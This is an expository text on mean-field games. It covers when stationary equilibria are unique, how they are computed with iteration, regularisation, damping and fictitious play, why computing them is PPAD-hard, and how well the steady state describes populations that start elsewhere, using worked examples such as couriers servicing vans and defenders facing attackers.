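Suppose that players respond to a single number z, such as the share of good vans, and let Γ(z) be the value of z that their best replies produce. An equilibrium is a z with Γ(z) = z, so there is at most one if Γ falls as z rises. This happens in the town with weak demand, where more good vans mean lower income from each one, so fewer couriers service their vans.

Huang and Ma (2017), in *Mean Field Stochastic Games with Binary Action Spaces and Monotone Costs*, use this two-step argument for the risk game, and their 2019 paper combines it with the existence proof. They assume that the cost of being in state x is a product R_1(x)R_2(z), with R_2 increasing, so everyone's risk is more costly when average risk is higher.

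First, a higher z lowers the threshold. Dividing all costs by R_2(z) does not change the best policy, so raising z has the same effect as lowering the effort cost. Suppose instead that the effort cost rises, and consider a player who was indifferent between acting and waiting at the old threshold. If the player waits, their state can only get worse, so they will act next period. Waiting therefore delays all the extra costs by one period, which lowers their discounted value. The player now prefers to wait, so the threshold rises. Likewise, a lower effort cost lowers the threshold.

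Second, a lower threshold lowers the average state, because players reset earlier. Together, these steps show that a higher z produces a lower Γ(z).

In the numerical example, Γ(z) = 1 for z below about 0.11, because nobody makes an effort if others pose so little risk. It then falls to 1/4 as z approaches 0.91, and to 0 beyond that. It crosses the diagonal only at 0.346.

### Many states, one aggregate

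If a distribution has many states, it is less clear what "higher" means. Light and Weintraub use stochastic dominance: one distribution dominates another if, for every level, at least as large a share of its players is above that level. Their theorem assumes that a single aggregate of the distribution, such as total capacity, determines its effect on a player's rewards and transitions. They also assume that

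- a player in a higher state today is more likely to be in a high state tomorrow;
- a higher aggregate makes a player less likely to be in a high state tomorrow;
- for any fixed distribution of the others, a player's state has the same long-run distribution from every start;
- there is exactly one best reply to each distribution.

There is then at most one equilibrium. Suppose there were two, z and z′, and z′ had the higher aggregate. Place one group of players in a population that stays at z and an identical group in a population that stays at z′. The second group is less likely to move up, so after one period the first group's distribution dominates the second's. In the next period, the second group starts lower and again faces a less favourable environment, so it remains behind. In the long run, the first group's distribution converges to z and the second's to z′, so z dominates z′, which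 contradicts the assumption that z′ has the higher aggregate. If the aggregates are equal, players face the same problem in both equilibria, so they choose the same policy and end up with the same distribution.

In one example, a firm in state x has capacity q(x) and sells all of it at a price that falls with the industry's total capacity. It can invest to raise its state, which otherwise depreciates. If rivals have more capacity, the price is lower and the firm invests less. Light and Weintraub also cover investment in quality and advertising, sellers' reputations in an online market, and economies in which households save. The households' equilibrium is unique under conditions that make each household save less when others save more. Earlier studies of such models often analysed whichever equilibrium their algorithm found, and their predictions about a change in policy could depend on which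 one it was.

The theorem doesn't cover the couriers or the risk game, because in these games a better state today does not always lead to a better state tomorrow. A courier who services a worn van is certain to have a good one next week, while a courier who drives a good van has a good one next week with probability only 3/4. These games therefore need a separate argument.

### Monotonicity in the sense of Lasry and Lions

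The best-known uniqueness condition in mean-field games comes from Lasry and Lions. Suppose that transitions do not depend on the distribution and that rewards have the form r(x,a) + F(x,z). The condition is that for any two distributions,

Σ_x (z(x) − z′(x)) (F(x,z) − F(x,z′)) ≤ 0,

with strict inequality if z and z′ differ. Roughly, states that gain players become less attractive.

This condition ensures that there is at most one time-varying equilibrium from a given starting distribution. If there were two, an agent in either one could not increase its expected discounted reward by switching to the other's policy. Adding the two resulting inequalities cancels r and leaves a discounted sum of the expression above that is at least zero, which contradicts the condition.

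Two stationary equilibria, however, have different starting distributions, so an agent who adopts the other policy does not immediately have the other distribution. Let V and V′ be the value functions in the two equilibria. Averaging each Bellman equation over both distributions and combining the results gives

Σ_x (z(x) − z′(x)) (F(x,z) − F(x,z′)) ≥ (1 − γ) Σ_x (z(x) − z′(x)) (V(x) − V′(x)).

The right-hand side can be negative, and then there is no contradiction.

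For example, suppose couriers can join a club for two weeks, and γ = 0.8. Joining costs 0.8 in the week before membership starts. In their first week, members receive help worth 30 times the share of couriers in their second week. In their second week, they must give help, at a cost of 30 times the share of couriers in their first week. Afterwards they can join again.

If nobody is a member, joining costs 0.8 and brings no help, so nobody joins. If a third of the couriers are free, a third are in their first week and a third in their second, joining is worth −0.8 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.64 × 10 = 0.8. Every free courier then joins and the shares stay the same. So there are two stationary equilibria.

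Members receive exactly as much help in total as they give, so the sum in Lasry and Lions's condition is zero. If we also charge couriers 0.1 times the share of couriers in their own state, the sum becomes strictly negative, but both equilibria remain. Both exist because couriers receive help a week before they have to repay it. The effect of this delay goes to zero as couriers become more patient, as does the factor 1 − γ.

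Light and Weintraub remark that Lasry and Lions's monotonicity condition does not hold in their applications. In the capacity example, the weak inequality holds because it reduces to (P(K) − P(K′))(K − K′) ≤ 0, where K is total capacity and P is the price. But as the club example shows, monotonicity would not be enough to prove that the steady state is unique. One can instead assume that the whole loop is a contraction, which also gives an algorithm.

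### When a crowd attracts

If players benefit from being in a crowded state, the loop slopes upwards and can cross the diagonal several times. In an example from Neumann, customers choose between two mobile phone providers in continuous time. A customer of provider i receives ln(m_i) + s_i per unit of time, where m_i is the provider's market share and s_i is its quality. Customers who want to switch do so at rate b, and lose c per unit of time until then. Customers who want to stay also switch at a small rate ε, for example because a family member changes the contract.

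Take b = 1, ε = 0.1, c = 3, a discount rate of 0.1 and equal quality. Neumann's formulas then imply that customers of provider 2 want to switch if provider 1 has more than 73.1 percent of the market, and customers of provider 1 want to switch if it has less than 26.9 percent. There are five equilibria:

| Market share of provider 1 | Customers of provider 1 | Customers of provider 2 |
|---|---|---|
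| 9.1% | switch | stay |
| 26.9% | switch with probability 0.19 | stay |
| 50% | stay | stay |
| 73.1% | stay | switch with probability 0.19 |
| 90.9% | stay | switch |

In the first and last rows, the smaller provider has customers only because of accidental switches. If the switching cost is above about 6.9, only the even split remains, because joining even a very large provider is not worth that cost. The model can have between one and five equilibria, depending on the parameters.

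A general result in Neumann implies that the table is complete. If transition rates do not depend on the distribution and every policy eventually leads from each state to every other, each pure policy has exactly one stationary distribution. We can check whether the policy is optimal at that distribution, then look for mixtures at the distributions where policies tie.

### Two populations

Two populations together can have several equilibria even if each has a unique steady state whenever the other's distribution is fixed, as with the couriers and shops. A good van earns 10, plus 20 times the share of busy shops, minus 10 times the share of good vans. For any given share of busy shops, more good vans lower the income from each, so the couriers' loop slopes downwards and has one crossing. A busy shop earns 10 times the share of good vans, regardless of what other shops do, so the shops also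 have only one steady state, except when they are exactly indifferent.

When advertising costs 1, it pays if more than 20 percent of vans are good, and the only equilibrium has 80 percent good vans and 50 percent busy shops. When it costs 1.5, it pays only if more than 30 percent of vans are good.

| Share of good vans | Share of busy shops | Couriers with a worn van | Quiet shops |
|---|---|---|---|
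| 80% | 50% | service | advertise |
| 30% | 2.5% | service with probability 0.11 | advertise with probability 0.03 |
| 25% | 0 | service with probability 0.08 | do nothing |

In the last row, a good van earns 10 − 2.5 = 7.5, so couriers are indifferent. A busy shop would earn only 2.5, too little to justify advertising.

Each population's own loop slopes downwards or is flat, but the loop through both populations slopes upwards, because more good vans encourage shops to advertise and more busy shops encourage couriers to service their vans. The loop would also slope upwards if each population discouraged the other, since two reversals cancel out. The loop through defenders and attackers slopes downwards, because more exposed systems attract attackers, but more attackers lead defenders to repair.

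Light and Weintraub extend their theorem to players of several types, with the same conditions for each type. All types must respond negatively to the same aggregate of the whole population. This suits firms that differ in their costs and compete in one market, but not couriers and shops. If two aggregates matter, their result allows several equilibria, but none can be higher than another in both. In the couriers' town, both shares are higher in the equilibrium in the first row than in the one in the third, which is possible only because shops and couriers benefit from each other.

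### How the steady state moves with a cost

A downward-sloping loop also makes it possible to predict the effect of changing a parameter, such as the discount factor or the cost of investment. Light and Weintraub show that if the change makes players more likely to move to high states when the distribution is held fixed, it also raises the aggregate in the unique equilibrium. The population's response dampens the effect without reversing it. If the change raises Γ by a small amount h and the slope of Γ is −k, the crossing moves up by only h/(1 + k).

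Suppose the garage in the town with weak demand starts charging 1 for a service. A good van must now earn 8 instead of 7.5 to make servicing worthwhile, so the share of good vans falls from 60 to 55 percent.

In the risk game, Huang and Ma prove that a higher effort cost raises every player's total cost, as well as the threshold and the average risk. In their example, a player who starts at 0 has a total discounted cost of 3.50, and raising the effort cost by 0.01 increases it by about 0.046. Huang and Ma's formulas would give an increase of only 0.035 if the other players' average risk stayed the same. The rest, almost a quarter of the increase, is due to the other players' weaker efforts.

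These predictions do not carry over to two populations. In the attacker-defender example, a higher arming cost changed the defenders' behaviour instead of the attackers'. The predictions also fail when there are several equilibria. Suppose provider 1 becomes better than provider 2 by an amount D = s_1 − s_2. In the equilibrium where provider 1 has 26.9 percent of the market, its share has to fall to keep its customers indifferent. With D = 0.5, its share is 18.2 percent.

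As D increases, provider 1's market share does not fall in either the lowest or the highest equilibrium. In the lowest, its share is 9.1 percent until D reaches about 1.3. Beyond that, only the equilibrium with a 90.9 percent share remains, so a small improvement can move provider 1 from the low share to the high one.

Light and Weintraub credit Sachin Adlakha and Ramesh Johari with a general result of this kind from 2013, for games in which a higher population distribution makes each player more likely to move up. In these games, the highest equilibrium rises with any parameter that encourages players to move up. *Multiple equilibria in mean-field game models for large oligopolies with strategic complementarities* (2024) studies how the lowest and highest equilibria of time-varying games depend on a parameter of the price function. If a firm's revenue at a given output rises with both this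 parameter and the average output of the others, firms' optimal rewards in equilibrium also rise with the parameter. In two of the paper's examples, the highest equilibrium also has the highest reward.

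## How is a stationary equilibrium computed, and how hard is that?

The obvious way to find a stationary equilibrium follows its definition:

1. Guess the distributions z_1 and z_2.
2. Solve each population's Bellman equation for these distributions, which gives the best replies.
3. Work out the distributions that these policies produce.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new distributions, and stop when they no longer change.

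Each round of the loop solves one single-agent decision problem per population, which is easy. The loop may never stop, but if it does, the result is an equilibrium, because the policies are optimal for the distributions they reproduce.

### A loop that never settles

In the game between defenders and attackers, defenders gain by repairing if the active share m is above 0.4, and attackers gain by arming if the exposed share x is above 0.5. Suppose that in step 3 each population moves all the way to the steady state of its new policy.

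| Current (x, m) | Exposed defenders | Idle attackers | Next (x, m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3/4) | repair | arm | (1/4, 3/4) |
| (1/4, 3/4) | repair | wait | (1/4, 0) |
| (1/4, 0) | wait | wait | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | wait | arm | (1, 3/4) |

The loop returns to its starting point after four rounds and never reaches the equilibrium at (0.5, 0.4). Starting closer to the equilibrium doesn't help. From (0.51, 0.41), every exposed defender repairs and every idle attacker arms, so the next pair is (1/4, 3/4), which is on the cycle.

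Ghosh and Aggarwal move the populations forward by only one period in step 3. In this game, that version settles into a six-round cycle, with the exposed share ranging from about 8 to 77 percent and the active share from about 13 to 96 percent. Guo and Laurière describe the same kind of failure in time-varying games and illustrate it with a model of a crowd moving on a grid. They attribute it to best replies that change drastically after a small change in the distribution.

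### A condition that guarantees convergence

Such a loop must converge if the map Φ that it applies is a contraction, meaning that Φ multiplies the distance between any two points by at most a constant c < 1, as the Bellman operator does. This follows from Banach's fixed-point theorem, which holds on every complete space (one without gaps, like the set of distributions over finitely many states).

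Each step of the loop is at most c times as long as the one before. If the first step has length d, the steps add up to at most d/(1 − c), so the sequence converges, and since Φ is continuous, the limit is a fixed point. Φ brings any two different points closer together but doesn't move fixed points, so there is only one.

Ghosh and Aggarwal apply this theorem to their one-period loop. They measure the distance between two distributions by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that players would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance between two policies is the largest such distance between their action probabilities in any state. Their condition uses three constants:

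- d1 bounds how far the best replies move when the distributions move by one unit.
- d2 bounds how far next period's distributions move when the policies move by one unit and today's distributions stay fixed.
- d3 bounds how far next period's distributions move when today's distributions move by one unit and the policies stay fixed.

Their theorem is that a stationary equilibrium exists if d1·d2 + d3 < 1. To prove it, write B(z) for the best replies to z, and F(π, z) for the distributions one period after z under the policies π. The loop applies Φ(z) = F(B(z), z). For any two pairs of distributions z and z′, the triangle inequality gives

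dist(Φ(z), Φ(z′)) ≤ dist(F(B(z), z), F(B(z′), z)) + dist(F(B(z′), z), F(B(z′), z′)).

In the first term on the right, only the policies differ, by at most d1 dist(z, z′), so the term is at most d2·d1 dist(z, z′). In the other term, only the starting distributions differ, so it is at most d3 dist(z, z′). The loop is therefore a contraction with factor d1·d2 + d3. Ghosh and Aggarwal also conclude that the loop converges to a stationary equilibrium, and by Banach's theorem that equilibrium is unique.

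### Do games satisfy the condition?

The theorem is correct, but its premises are hard to meet. With finitely many actions, d1 is usually infinite. For example, exposed defenders switch from never repairing to always repairing when m rises past 0.4. Their policy changes by a full unit however small that rise is, so no finite d1 satisfies the premise. More generally, Neumann's result on ties implies that if every distribution has only one best reply, that reply is the same for every distribution. Ghosh and Aggarwal note that their assumption takes a more explicit form when the set of actions is convex and rewards are quadratic in the action, which lets the best action change gradually.

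The other problem is their lemma for finding d3. It sets d3 = (diameter of the state space) × c2/2, where c2 measures how strongly the transition probabilities react to the population. Suppose every agent always stays in its current state. Transition probabilities then don't react to the population, so c2 = 0 and the lemma gives d3 = 0. But next period's distribution is the same as today's, so any two distributions stay the same distance apart, and d3 is actually 1. The lemma leaves out the fact that agents who start in different states tend to end up in different states.

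The mistake affects their cyber-attack simulation. Transitions there don't depend on the population either, so the lemma gives 0 again. But under a policy that resets in state 0.9 and not in state 1, defenders who are all at 0.9 move to 0 next period, while defenders who are all at 1 stay there. The distance between the two populations grows from 0.1 to 1, so d3 is at least 10, and the condition fails whatever d1 and d2 are.

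### Smoothing the best reply

The usual remedy for jumping best replies is regularisation. Each agent pays a penalty that depends on its policy and is strictly convex, so that there is always exactly one best reply and it changes smoothly. A common choice subtracts

λ Σ_a π(a|x) log π(a|x)

from the reward in state x. This sum is lowest when all actions are equally likely, so the penalty favours randomising. The best reply is then

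π(a|x) = exp(Q(x,a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(x,b)/λ),

which is called a softmax policy. Suppose repairing is worth 0.1 more than waiting. Without regularisation, every exposed defender repairs. With λ = 0.1, they repair with probability 0.73, and with λ = 0.5 with probability 0.55.

The drawback is that the loop now solves for the equilibrium of a slightly different game. The equilibria for the defenders and attackers, with the penalty applied in the states where they have a choice, are as follows.

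| Weight λ | Exposed share x | Active share m | Loop with full steady-state updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | cycles |
| 0.1 | 0.472 | 0.423 | keeps swinging |
| 0.5 | 0.489 | 0.474 | converges |

With λ = 0.5, every two rounds shrink the distance to the equilibrium by at least two thirds, whatever the starting point. But the loop converges to a state with 47 percent active attackers, where every exposed defender in the original game would want to repair. With λ = 0.1, the equilibrium is closer to that of the original game, but the loop doesn't converge to it. The loop stops converging when λ falls below about 0.2.

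### Many populations

When many populations react to one another, small reactions can add up. Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Variational Contraction Conditions for Iterative Algorithms...*, derive an explicit contraction condition for N regularised populations that interact only through their state distributions. Their algorithm repeatedly solves every population's Bellman equation and then moves the distributions forward by one period, as in Ghosh and Aggarwal's method.

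Between any two situations, the reward of an agent in population i differs by at most L_i D, and its transition probabilities differ by at most K_i D in total, where L_i and K_i are constants for that population. D is the sum of 1 if the agent's state differs, 2 if its action differs, and the total absolute difference in all the populations' distributions.

Now let the distributions change by a total of δ. The change spreads through the loop as follows:

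- The Q-values of population i change by at most L̄_i δ/(1 − γ_i), where L̄_i = L_i/(1 − γ_i K_i/2).
- Regularisation with weight λ_i limits the resulting change in policy to 1/λ_i times as much.
- The new policy moves next period's distribution by at most K_i times the change in policy, which gives G_i δ, where G_i = L̄_i K_i/(λ_i(1 − γ_i)).
- The transition probabilities also react directly to the distributions, which adds at most K_i δ.

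So a change in another population's distribution affects population i with strength at most s_i = K_i + G_i. A change in population i's own distribution affects it with strength at most 1.5 s_i, because its players then also start from different states.

Aydın and Başar collect these numbers in an N × N matrix, whose entry in row i and column j bounds the effect of population j on population i. After each round of the loop, the vector of distances is at most this matrix times the previous vector. If the matrix's spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1, the distances shrink to zero over many rounds and the loop converges. A single round may still increase some distances, which is why Aydın and Başar call the loop "eventually contractive".

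For more than a few populations, there is generally no formula for the spectral radius, but there is a simple test of whether it is below 1. Let r be the spectral radius and h the corresponding eigenvector, whose entries are positive. Row i of the eigenvector equation is

(s_i/2) h_i + s_i Σ_j h_j = r h_i.

Solving for h_i and summing over i, the total Σ_j h_j cancels and leaves

Σ_i s_i/(r − s_i/2) = 1.

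The left-hand side falls as r rises. Therefore r is below 1 exactly when the sum is already below 1 at r = 1, that is, when

Σ_i s_i/(1 − s_i/2) < 1,

and every s_i is below 2.

Suppose every population has K = L = 0.1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a regularisation weight of 1. Then L̄ = 0.1/0.955 ≈ 0.105, G ≈ 0.105 and s ≈ 0.205, so each population adds about 0.228 to the sum. The condition therefore holds for four populations, where the sum is 0.91, but fails for five, where it is 1.14. With a weight of 0.5, each population adds about 0.366, so the condition holds for two populations but fails for three. With ten such populations, no weight is large enough, because the direct effect K alone makes the sum too large.

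In these games, an agent's actions have little effect on its next state or its payoff. With K = 0.1, changing action shifts at most 10 percentage points of probability between next states. A penalty weight of 1 is also large relative to the rewards. The Q-values of two actions in the same state differ by at most 2L̄ ≈ 0.21, so with two actions and the softmax penalty, an agent chooses either one with a probability of at most about 55 percent. With a weight of 0.5, the limit is about 60 percent. The loop provably converges here, but partly because the penalty makes every agent's policy almost uniform.

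The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. In the defender–attacker game, repairing and waiting lead to different states with certainty, so K is at least 1. Each population then adds at least 2 to the sum, so the condition fails for every weight. But with λ = 0.5, the one-period loop converges when started near the equilibrium, shrinking small errors by more than half per round on average.

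### Updating some populations faster

Aydın and Başar show that letting the attackers settle down completely before the defenders make their next move doesn't relax the condition if we know only the constants in the matrix.

With two populations, let a and d be their effects on themselves, b the effect of the second on the first, and c the effect of the first on the second. If a < 1 and we iterate the first population until it settles, a change of δ in the second moves the settled distribution by up to bδ/(1 − a). One update of the second population then multiplies the distance between two of its distributions by up to d + bc/(1 − a). This factor is below 1 exactly when bc < (1 − a)(1 − d). If the effects are positive and a and d are below 1, this condition is equivalent to the matrix of effects having a spectral radius below 1.

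The same argument applies if we change the order of the calculations within a round. Instead of solving the Bellman equations completely each time, we can update the Q-functions once, update the distributions once, and repeat. This method passes the test in exactly the same games.

The result concerns what we can prove using only upper bounds on the size of each effect, without knowing its direction. In a particular game, changing the speeds can still help. The directions also matter for the next method.

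### Smaller steps

Damping means moving only part of the way towards the new distributions in each round:

z_new = (1 − w) z_old + w Φ(z_old), with w between 0 and 1.

Damping leaves the fixed points unchanged. For the defenders and attackers with λ = 0.1, the undamped loop roughly doubles small errors in each round. Near the equilibrium, a small increase in m lowers the next x by about 1.9 times as much, and a small increase in x raises the next m by about 2.1 times as much. Each population overshoots, and the errors circle around the equilibrium. The errors shrink if each round moves less than about 39 percent of the way to the undamped update.

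Guo and Laurière prove a general version in their setting of time-varying games. Let G(z) = z − Φ(z) be the error in the consistency condition, and suppose there are positive constants a and b such that, for all z and z′,

⟨G(z) − G(z′), z − z′⟩ ≥ a‖z − z′‖² and ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ b‖z − z′‖.

Then the damped loop is a contraction for every w ≤ 1 below 2a/b². The left inequality requires that moving against the error brings two distributions closer together.

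They also give an example where damping cannot help. Players choose between two actions and use a softmax policy with weight λ. If each action becomes less attractive by β times the share choosing it, the slope of the response lies between −β/(2λ) and 0, and the loop converges for small enough w. If each action instead becomes more attractive by β times that share, the slope at the even split is β/(2λ). When this slope is above 1, the loop moves away from the even split for every w, and a smaller w only slows it. In Neumann's model, the even split between mobile phone providers is stable only because switching costs keep customers from changing provider.

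### Averaging over past play

In fictitious play, agents best reply to the average of all distributions so far, not to the latest one. Guo and Laurière describe this averaging as damping with a weight of 1/(k + 1) in round k. The method needs no regularisation, so it avoids the bias that regularisation introduces.

We can run it on the original game between defenders and attackers, starting from (1, 3/4) and letting agents wait when they are indifferent. The replies still jump between the extremes, but the averages spiral slowly towards (0.5, 0.4). The average active share reaches successive peaks of about 0.54 after 18 rounds, 0.50 after 48 and 0.48 after 96. After 100 rounds, the averages are 0.49 and 0.46. The swings shrink roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so one more decimal place of accuracy would take a hundred times as many rounds.

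The answer is the average joint distribution over states and actions, not the last reply, which is always a pure policy in this game. We can recover a policy from this average, but Guo and Laurière warn that the policy need not reproduce it. Here it does, because we use each reply's full steady-state distribution and transitions don't depend on the population, so the average is also steady. Guo and Laurière also stress that fictitious play is not guaranteed to converge in arbitrary games. The known guarantees cover special classes, such as games that satisfy monotonicity conditions.

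### Learning from samples

The methods so far all use the reward function and the transition probabilities. If we don't know these but can observe or simulate agents, we can estimate the best replies. Ghosh and Aggarwal assume a simulator that returns a reward and a next state for any state, action and pair of distributions. They describe each population's policy by a parameter vector θ and improve θ step by step while holding the distributions fixed. Once θ has settled, they simulate many agents for one period to get the new distributions, then repeat.

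The algorithm needs an estimate of the gradient of the average value to improve θ. This gradient is an average of Q(x,a) ∇log π(a|x) over the states that an agent visits, with later visits counting for less. Both the Q-value and the visits involve infinitely many periods, so stopping after a fixed number would bias the estimate. With γ = 0.9, for example, stopping after 20 periods would ignore 12 percent of the total discount weight.

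Ghosh and Aggarwal avoid this by stopping simulations at random. To estimate a Q-value, they draw a last period T so that the probability of reaching period t is γ^(t/2), and multiply the reward in period t by γ^(t/2). On average, this reward then has weight γ^(t/2) × γ^(t/2) = γ^t, the correct discount. With γ = 0.9, a simulation lasts about 18 periods beyond the first on average. To choose the state at which to evaluate the gradient, they draw a separate stopping period, which equals t with probability (1 − γ)γ^t, so later states are sampled less often, in proportion to their discount.

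The estimates are therefore correct on average but can be noisy. Ghosh and Aggarwal suggest reducing the noise by subtracting an estimate of the value function. Their claim that θ converges to the optimal parameters needs more support. A gradient method stops where the gradient is zero, and the policy there need not be the best one. With a softmax policy, there may be no optimal θ. If the best reply is never to act, as in their simulation with the printed parameters, the policy only approaches it as θ grows without limit. The gradient shrinks along the way, so a convergence check can stop the search too early. This may be one reason the simulated policies were so far from best replies.

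Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, compare how many samples different methods need to reach accuracy ε in stationary games. The bounds range from about 1/ε² to 1/ε^(4|A|), where |A| is the number of actions. With two actions and ε = 0.1, these are a hundred and a hundred million samples, ignoring constants. All the bounds assume regularisation and populations that contract under every fixed policy.

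### Why no method is fast for every game

Yardim and colleagues also show why such assumptions are hard to avoid. Their result uses PPAD, a class of search problems that Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1994. These problems always have a solution, and the question is how long it takes to find one.

The problem that defines the class is called End of the Line. You start at a junction in an enormous network of one-way streets, where every junction has at most one street in and at most one street out. Your junction has a street out but none in. The path from it must end somewhere, because the network is finite and the path can't return to a junction it has already passed. The task is to find an end other than your own, using only a program that gives the neighbours of any junction you name. You could follow the path, but it may have exponentially many junctions.

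A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to the class PPAD and every other problem in the class can be translated into it efficiently. Finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game and finding approximate fixed points of continuous maps are both PPAD-complete. Researchers believe that these problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows at most like a power of the problem's size. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

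Yardim and colleagues prove that computing a stationary distribution is PPAD-complete even when the policy is fixed. The task is to find a distribution that stays the same from one period to the next, up to a small error. The transition probabilities depend continuously on the population, through formulas built from basic arithmetic, maxima and minima. The problem involves no optimisation, so the difficulty comes entirely from the consistency condition.

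The proof represents a circuit as a population of players. The circuit's gates add or compare numbers, and a gate's output can feed back into earlier gates, so finding values that satisfy all the gates is PPAD-complete. Each gate becomes a state, and the share of players in that state represents the gate's output. After visiting a gate's state, all players return to a base state. The probability of moving from the base state to a gate's state depends on the shares in the gate's input states. Yardim and colleagues choose these probabilities so that next period's share equals the gate's correct output. A steady distribution therefore gives values that satisfy all the gates.

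If transitions don't depend on the population, the steady distribution of a fixed policy is easy to compute by solving a system of linear equations. But finding an equilibrium can still be hard, as Yardim and colleagues show for two-period games where only the rewards depend on the population.

Computing stationary equilibria is also hard with only two populations. Any two-player game, in which player 1 receives A(i,j) and player 2 receives B(i,j) when they choose strategies i and j, can be turned into a stationary game. Each population has one state per strategy, and agents choose their next state freely. An agent of population 1 in state i earns Σ_j A(i,j) z_2(j), and an agent of population 2 in state j earns Σ_i z_1(i) B(i,j). Because the distributions are constant, agents always move to a state with the highest reward. In a steady state, every occupied state must therefore have the highest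 reward for its population, so (z_1, z_2) is a Nash equilibrium of the two-player game. An efficient method for all stationary games of this kind would efficiently find a Nash equilibrium of every two-player game.

### Structure that makes the problem easier

PPAD-completeness describes the worst case, which many games have enough structure to avoid. If a game satisfies a contraction condition, for example, the loop reaches an accuracy of ε in a number of rounds proportional to log(1/ε). Yardim and colleagues point out that for stationary games, guarantees of this kind rely on heavy regularisation, which biases the answer. For finite-horizon games, there are also guarantees without contraction if transitions don't depend on the population and rewards satisfy a monotonicity condition.

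A stationary equilibrium is also easy to compute if players respond only to a single number, such as the average risk level in the risk game. We can then use bisection, even if best replies jump. Each step halves the interval that contains the equilibrium.

Bisection also solves the original game between defenders and attackers, where the basic loop failed. For each guess m, we compute the defenders' reply and its steady state x, and then the attackers' reply to x. The attackers respond with m = 3/4 if the guess is below 0.4 and with m = 0 if it is above, so each response shows whether the equilibrium is above or below the guess. Starting from the interval between 0 and 3/4, ten halvings locate the equilibrium share to within 0.001. With many states or many populations, the search is no longer over a single number.

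Another approach is to turn the equilibrium conditions into an optimisation problem. In equilibrium, every action in every state is either optimal or used by no players. Guo and Laurière add up the violations of such conditions, and the equilibria are the points where the total is zero. The method doesn't require a unique equilibrium, so it can find several. If rewards are linear in the distribution and transitions don't depend on it, one can in principle list all patterns of used and unused actions and solve a linear program for each. With ten states and two actions in each, there are 3^10 = 59,049 patterns. For general smooth games, Yardim and colleagues note that the optimisation method converges only if it starts close enough to a solution.

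Work since 2024 has mostly extended the conditions under which iteration succeeds. *Horizon-Independent Contraction for Continuous-Time Discounted Regularized Mean-Field Games* (Yan, Aydın and Başar, 2026) studies continuous-time games whose distributions change over time. Contraction conditions for such games usually become stricter as the horizon grows. Yan and colleagues find a condition that is the same for every horizon when the game has an entropy penalty and a high enough discount rate. The penalty still shifts the equilibrium, and they cite the PPAD result as evidence that the general problem is intractable.

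## How well does the steady state describe a population that is finite or starts elsewhere?

A real population rarely starts at the equilibrium distribution, and if it is finite, chance keeps pushing it away from there. How much this matters depends largely on whether small departures from the steady distribution shrink or grow over time. If they shrink, the starting point eventually stops mattering, and random disturbances fade before they can add up. If they grow, a steady state can satisfy every equilibrium condition and still not describe any population we would observe.

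### Departures that shrink, persist or grow

Suppose that defenders and attackers always follow their equilibrium policies, so a third of the exposed defenders repair in each period and two ninths of the idle attackers arm. The exposed share then follows

x′ = (1 − x)/3 + 2x/3 = 1/3 + x/3.

Each period, the distance between the share of exposed defenders and 1/2 shrinks to a third of its previous value. If every defender is exposed at the start, the share goes from 1 to 2/3, 5/9, 14/27 and so on. The active share m follows m′ = 2/9 + 4m/9, so its distance from 0.4 shrinks to four ninths of its previous value each period.

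In the illness example, the risk of falling ill grows with the share of people who are ill, i. This share follows i′ = 1.25i − 0.5i², which has steady states at zero and one half. Small departures from one half shrink by about a quarter per period, while small departures from zero grow by about a quarter. If 1 percent of people are ill, about 8 percent are ill ten periods later, and the share keeps rising towards one half. The steady state without illness therefore describes the population well only if nobody is ever ill.

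A population that starts away from the steady state can also stay equally far from it forever. *Dynamic Population Games* gives the example of a population whose transition probabilities do not depend on the distribution and form a periodic cycle. The customers around the lake, who all move one district clockwise every week, are such a population. Their only stationary distribution has a third of them in each of the three districts. If half of them start in one district and a quarter in each of the others, the largest group keeps moving around the lake and the distribution never evens out.

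This oscillation requires everyone to move at the same time. In the paper's other model, each agent acts independently at random times. If the customers move this way, once a week on average, a departure from the steady state shrinks by about 78 percent a week. Even with simultaneous weekly moves, departures shrink by about 15 percent a week if each customer has a 10 percent chance of staying put.

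### The best reply changes along the way

The steady-state policy need not be an equilibrium from other starting points, even if the population moves closer to the steady state over time. Suppose again that every defender is exposed at the start, that 40 percent of attackers are active, and that everyone follows the steady-state policies. The exposed share is above 1/2 in every period, so attacking has a higher payoff than in the steady state.

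Let D_t be the extra value of being active instead of idle in period t. In the steady state it is 1, so arming brings 0.9 × 1 next period and costs 0.9. If idle attackers arm whenever it pays, then

D_t = 0.8x_t + 0.6D_{t+1} − 0.9(D_{t+1} − 1),

and along this path D_t = 1 + (4/11) × 3^(−t). Arming therefore brings 0.11 more than it costs in the first period, 0.036 more in the second, and a third as much in each later period. Every idle attacker strictly prefers to arm, but the steady-state policy tells only two ninths of them to do so. An average attacker who switched to the best reply would gain about 0.07, on top of a total payoff of 0.63.

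There is an equilibrium from this start that reaches the steady state faster. In the first period, half of the exposed defenders repair instead of a third, and two ninths of the idle attackers arm, as in the steady state. The exposed share drops from 1 to 1/2 in one period, and everyone follows the steady-state policies from the second period on. The first-period choices are best replies because they affect only later payoffs, and from the second period on both populations face the steady-state shares that make them indifferent. The same construction works from any start with at least a quarter of defenders exposed and at most 60 percent of attackers active. From other starts, one period isn't enough to reach the steady state.

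In the couriers' original town, by contrast, servicing worn vans is always strictly better, so the steady-state policy is an equilibrium policy from every start. More generally, the steady-state policy is an equilibrium policy from all nearby starts if departures from the steady state shrink over time and players strictly prefer their equilibrium action in every state. A small change in rewards cannot reverse a strict preference, but it can make players who mix favor one action, because they are indifferent.

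### Do equilibria settle down in the long run?

*Convergence of Potential Mean-Field Games via Lyapunov Methods* (Höfer, 2026) determines where a time-varying equilibrium goes when the population starts far from the steady state and everyone responds optimally along the way. It treats one population in continuous time. Players move on a circle or a higher-dimensional torus, choosing their velocity subject to random noise of strength ν. A player at x has a running cost of half its squared speed plus f(x,μ), where μ is the population distribution, and discounts future costs at rate ρ.

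The main assumption is that the game has a potential, meaning a function F of the distribution such that f(x,μ) is the rate at which F rises when we add a little population at x. F must be bounded from below and f must be smooth. Monotonicity is not required, so players may like crowds.

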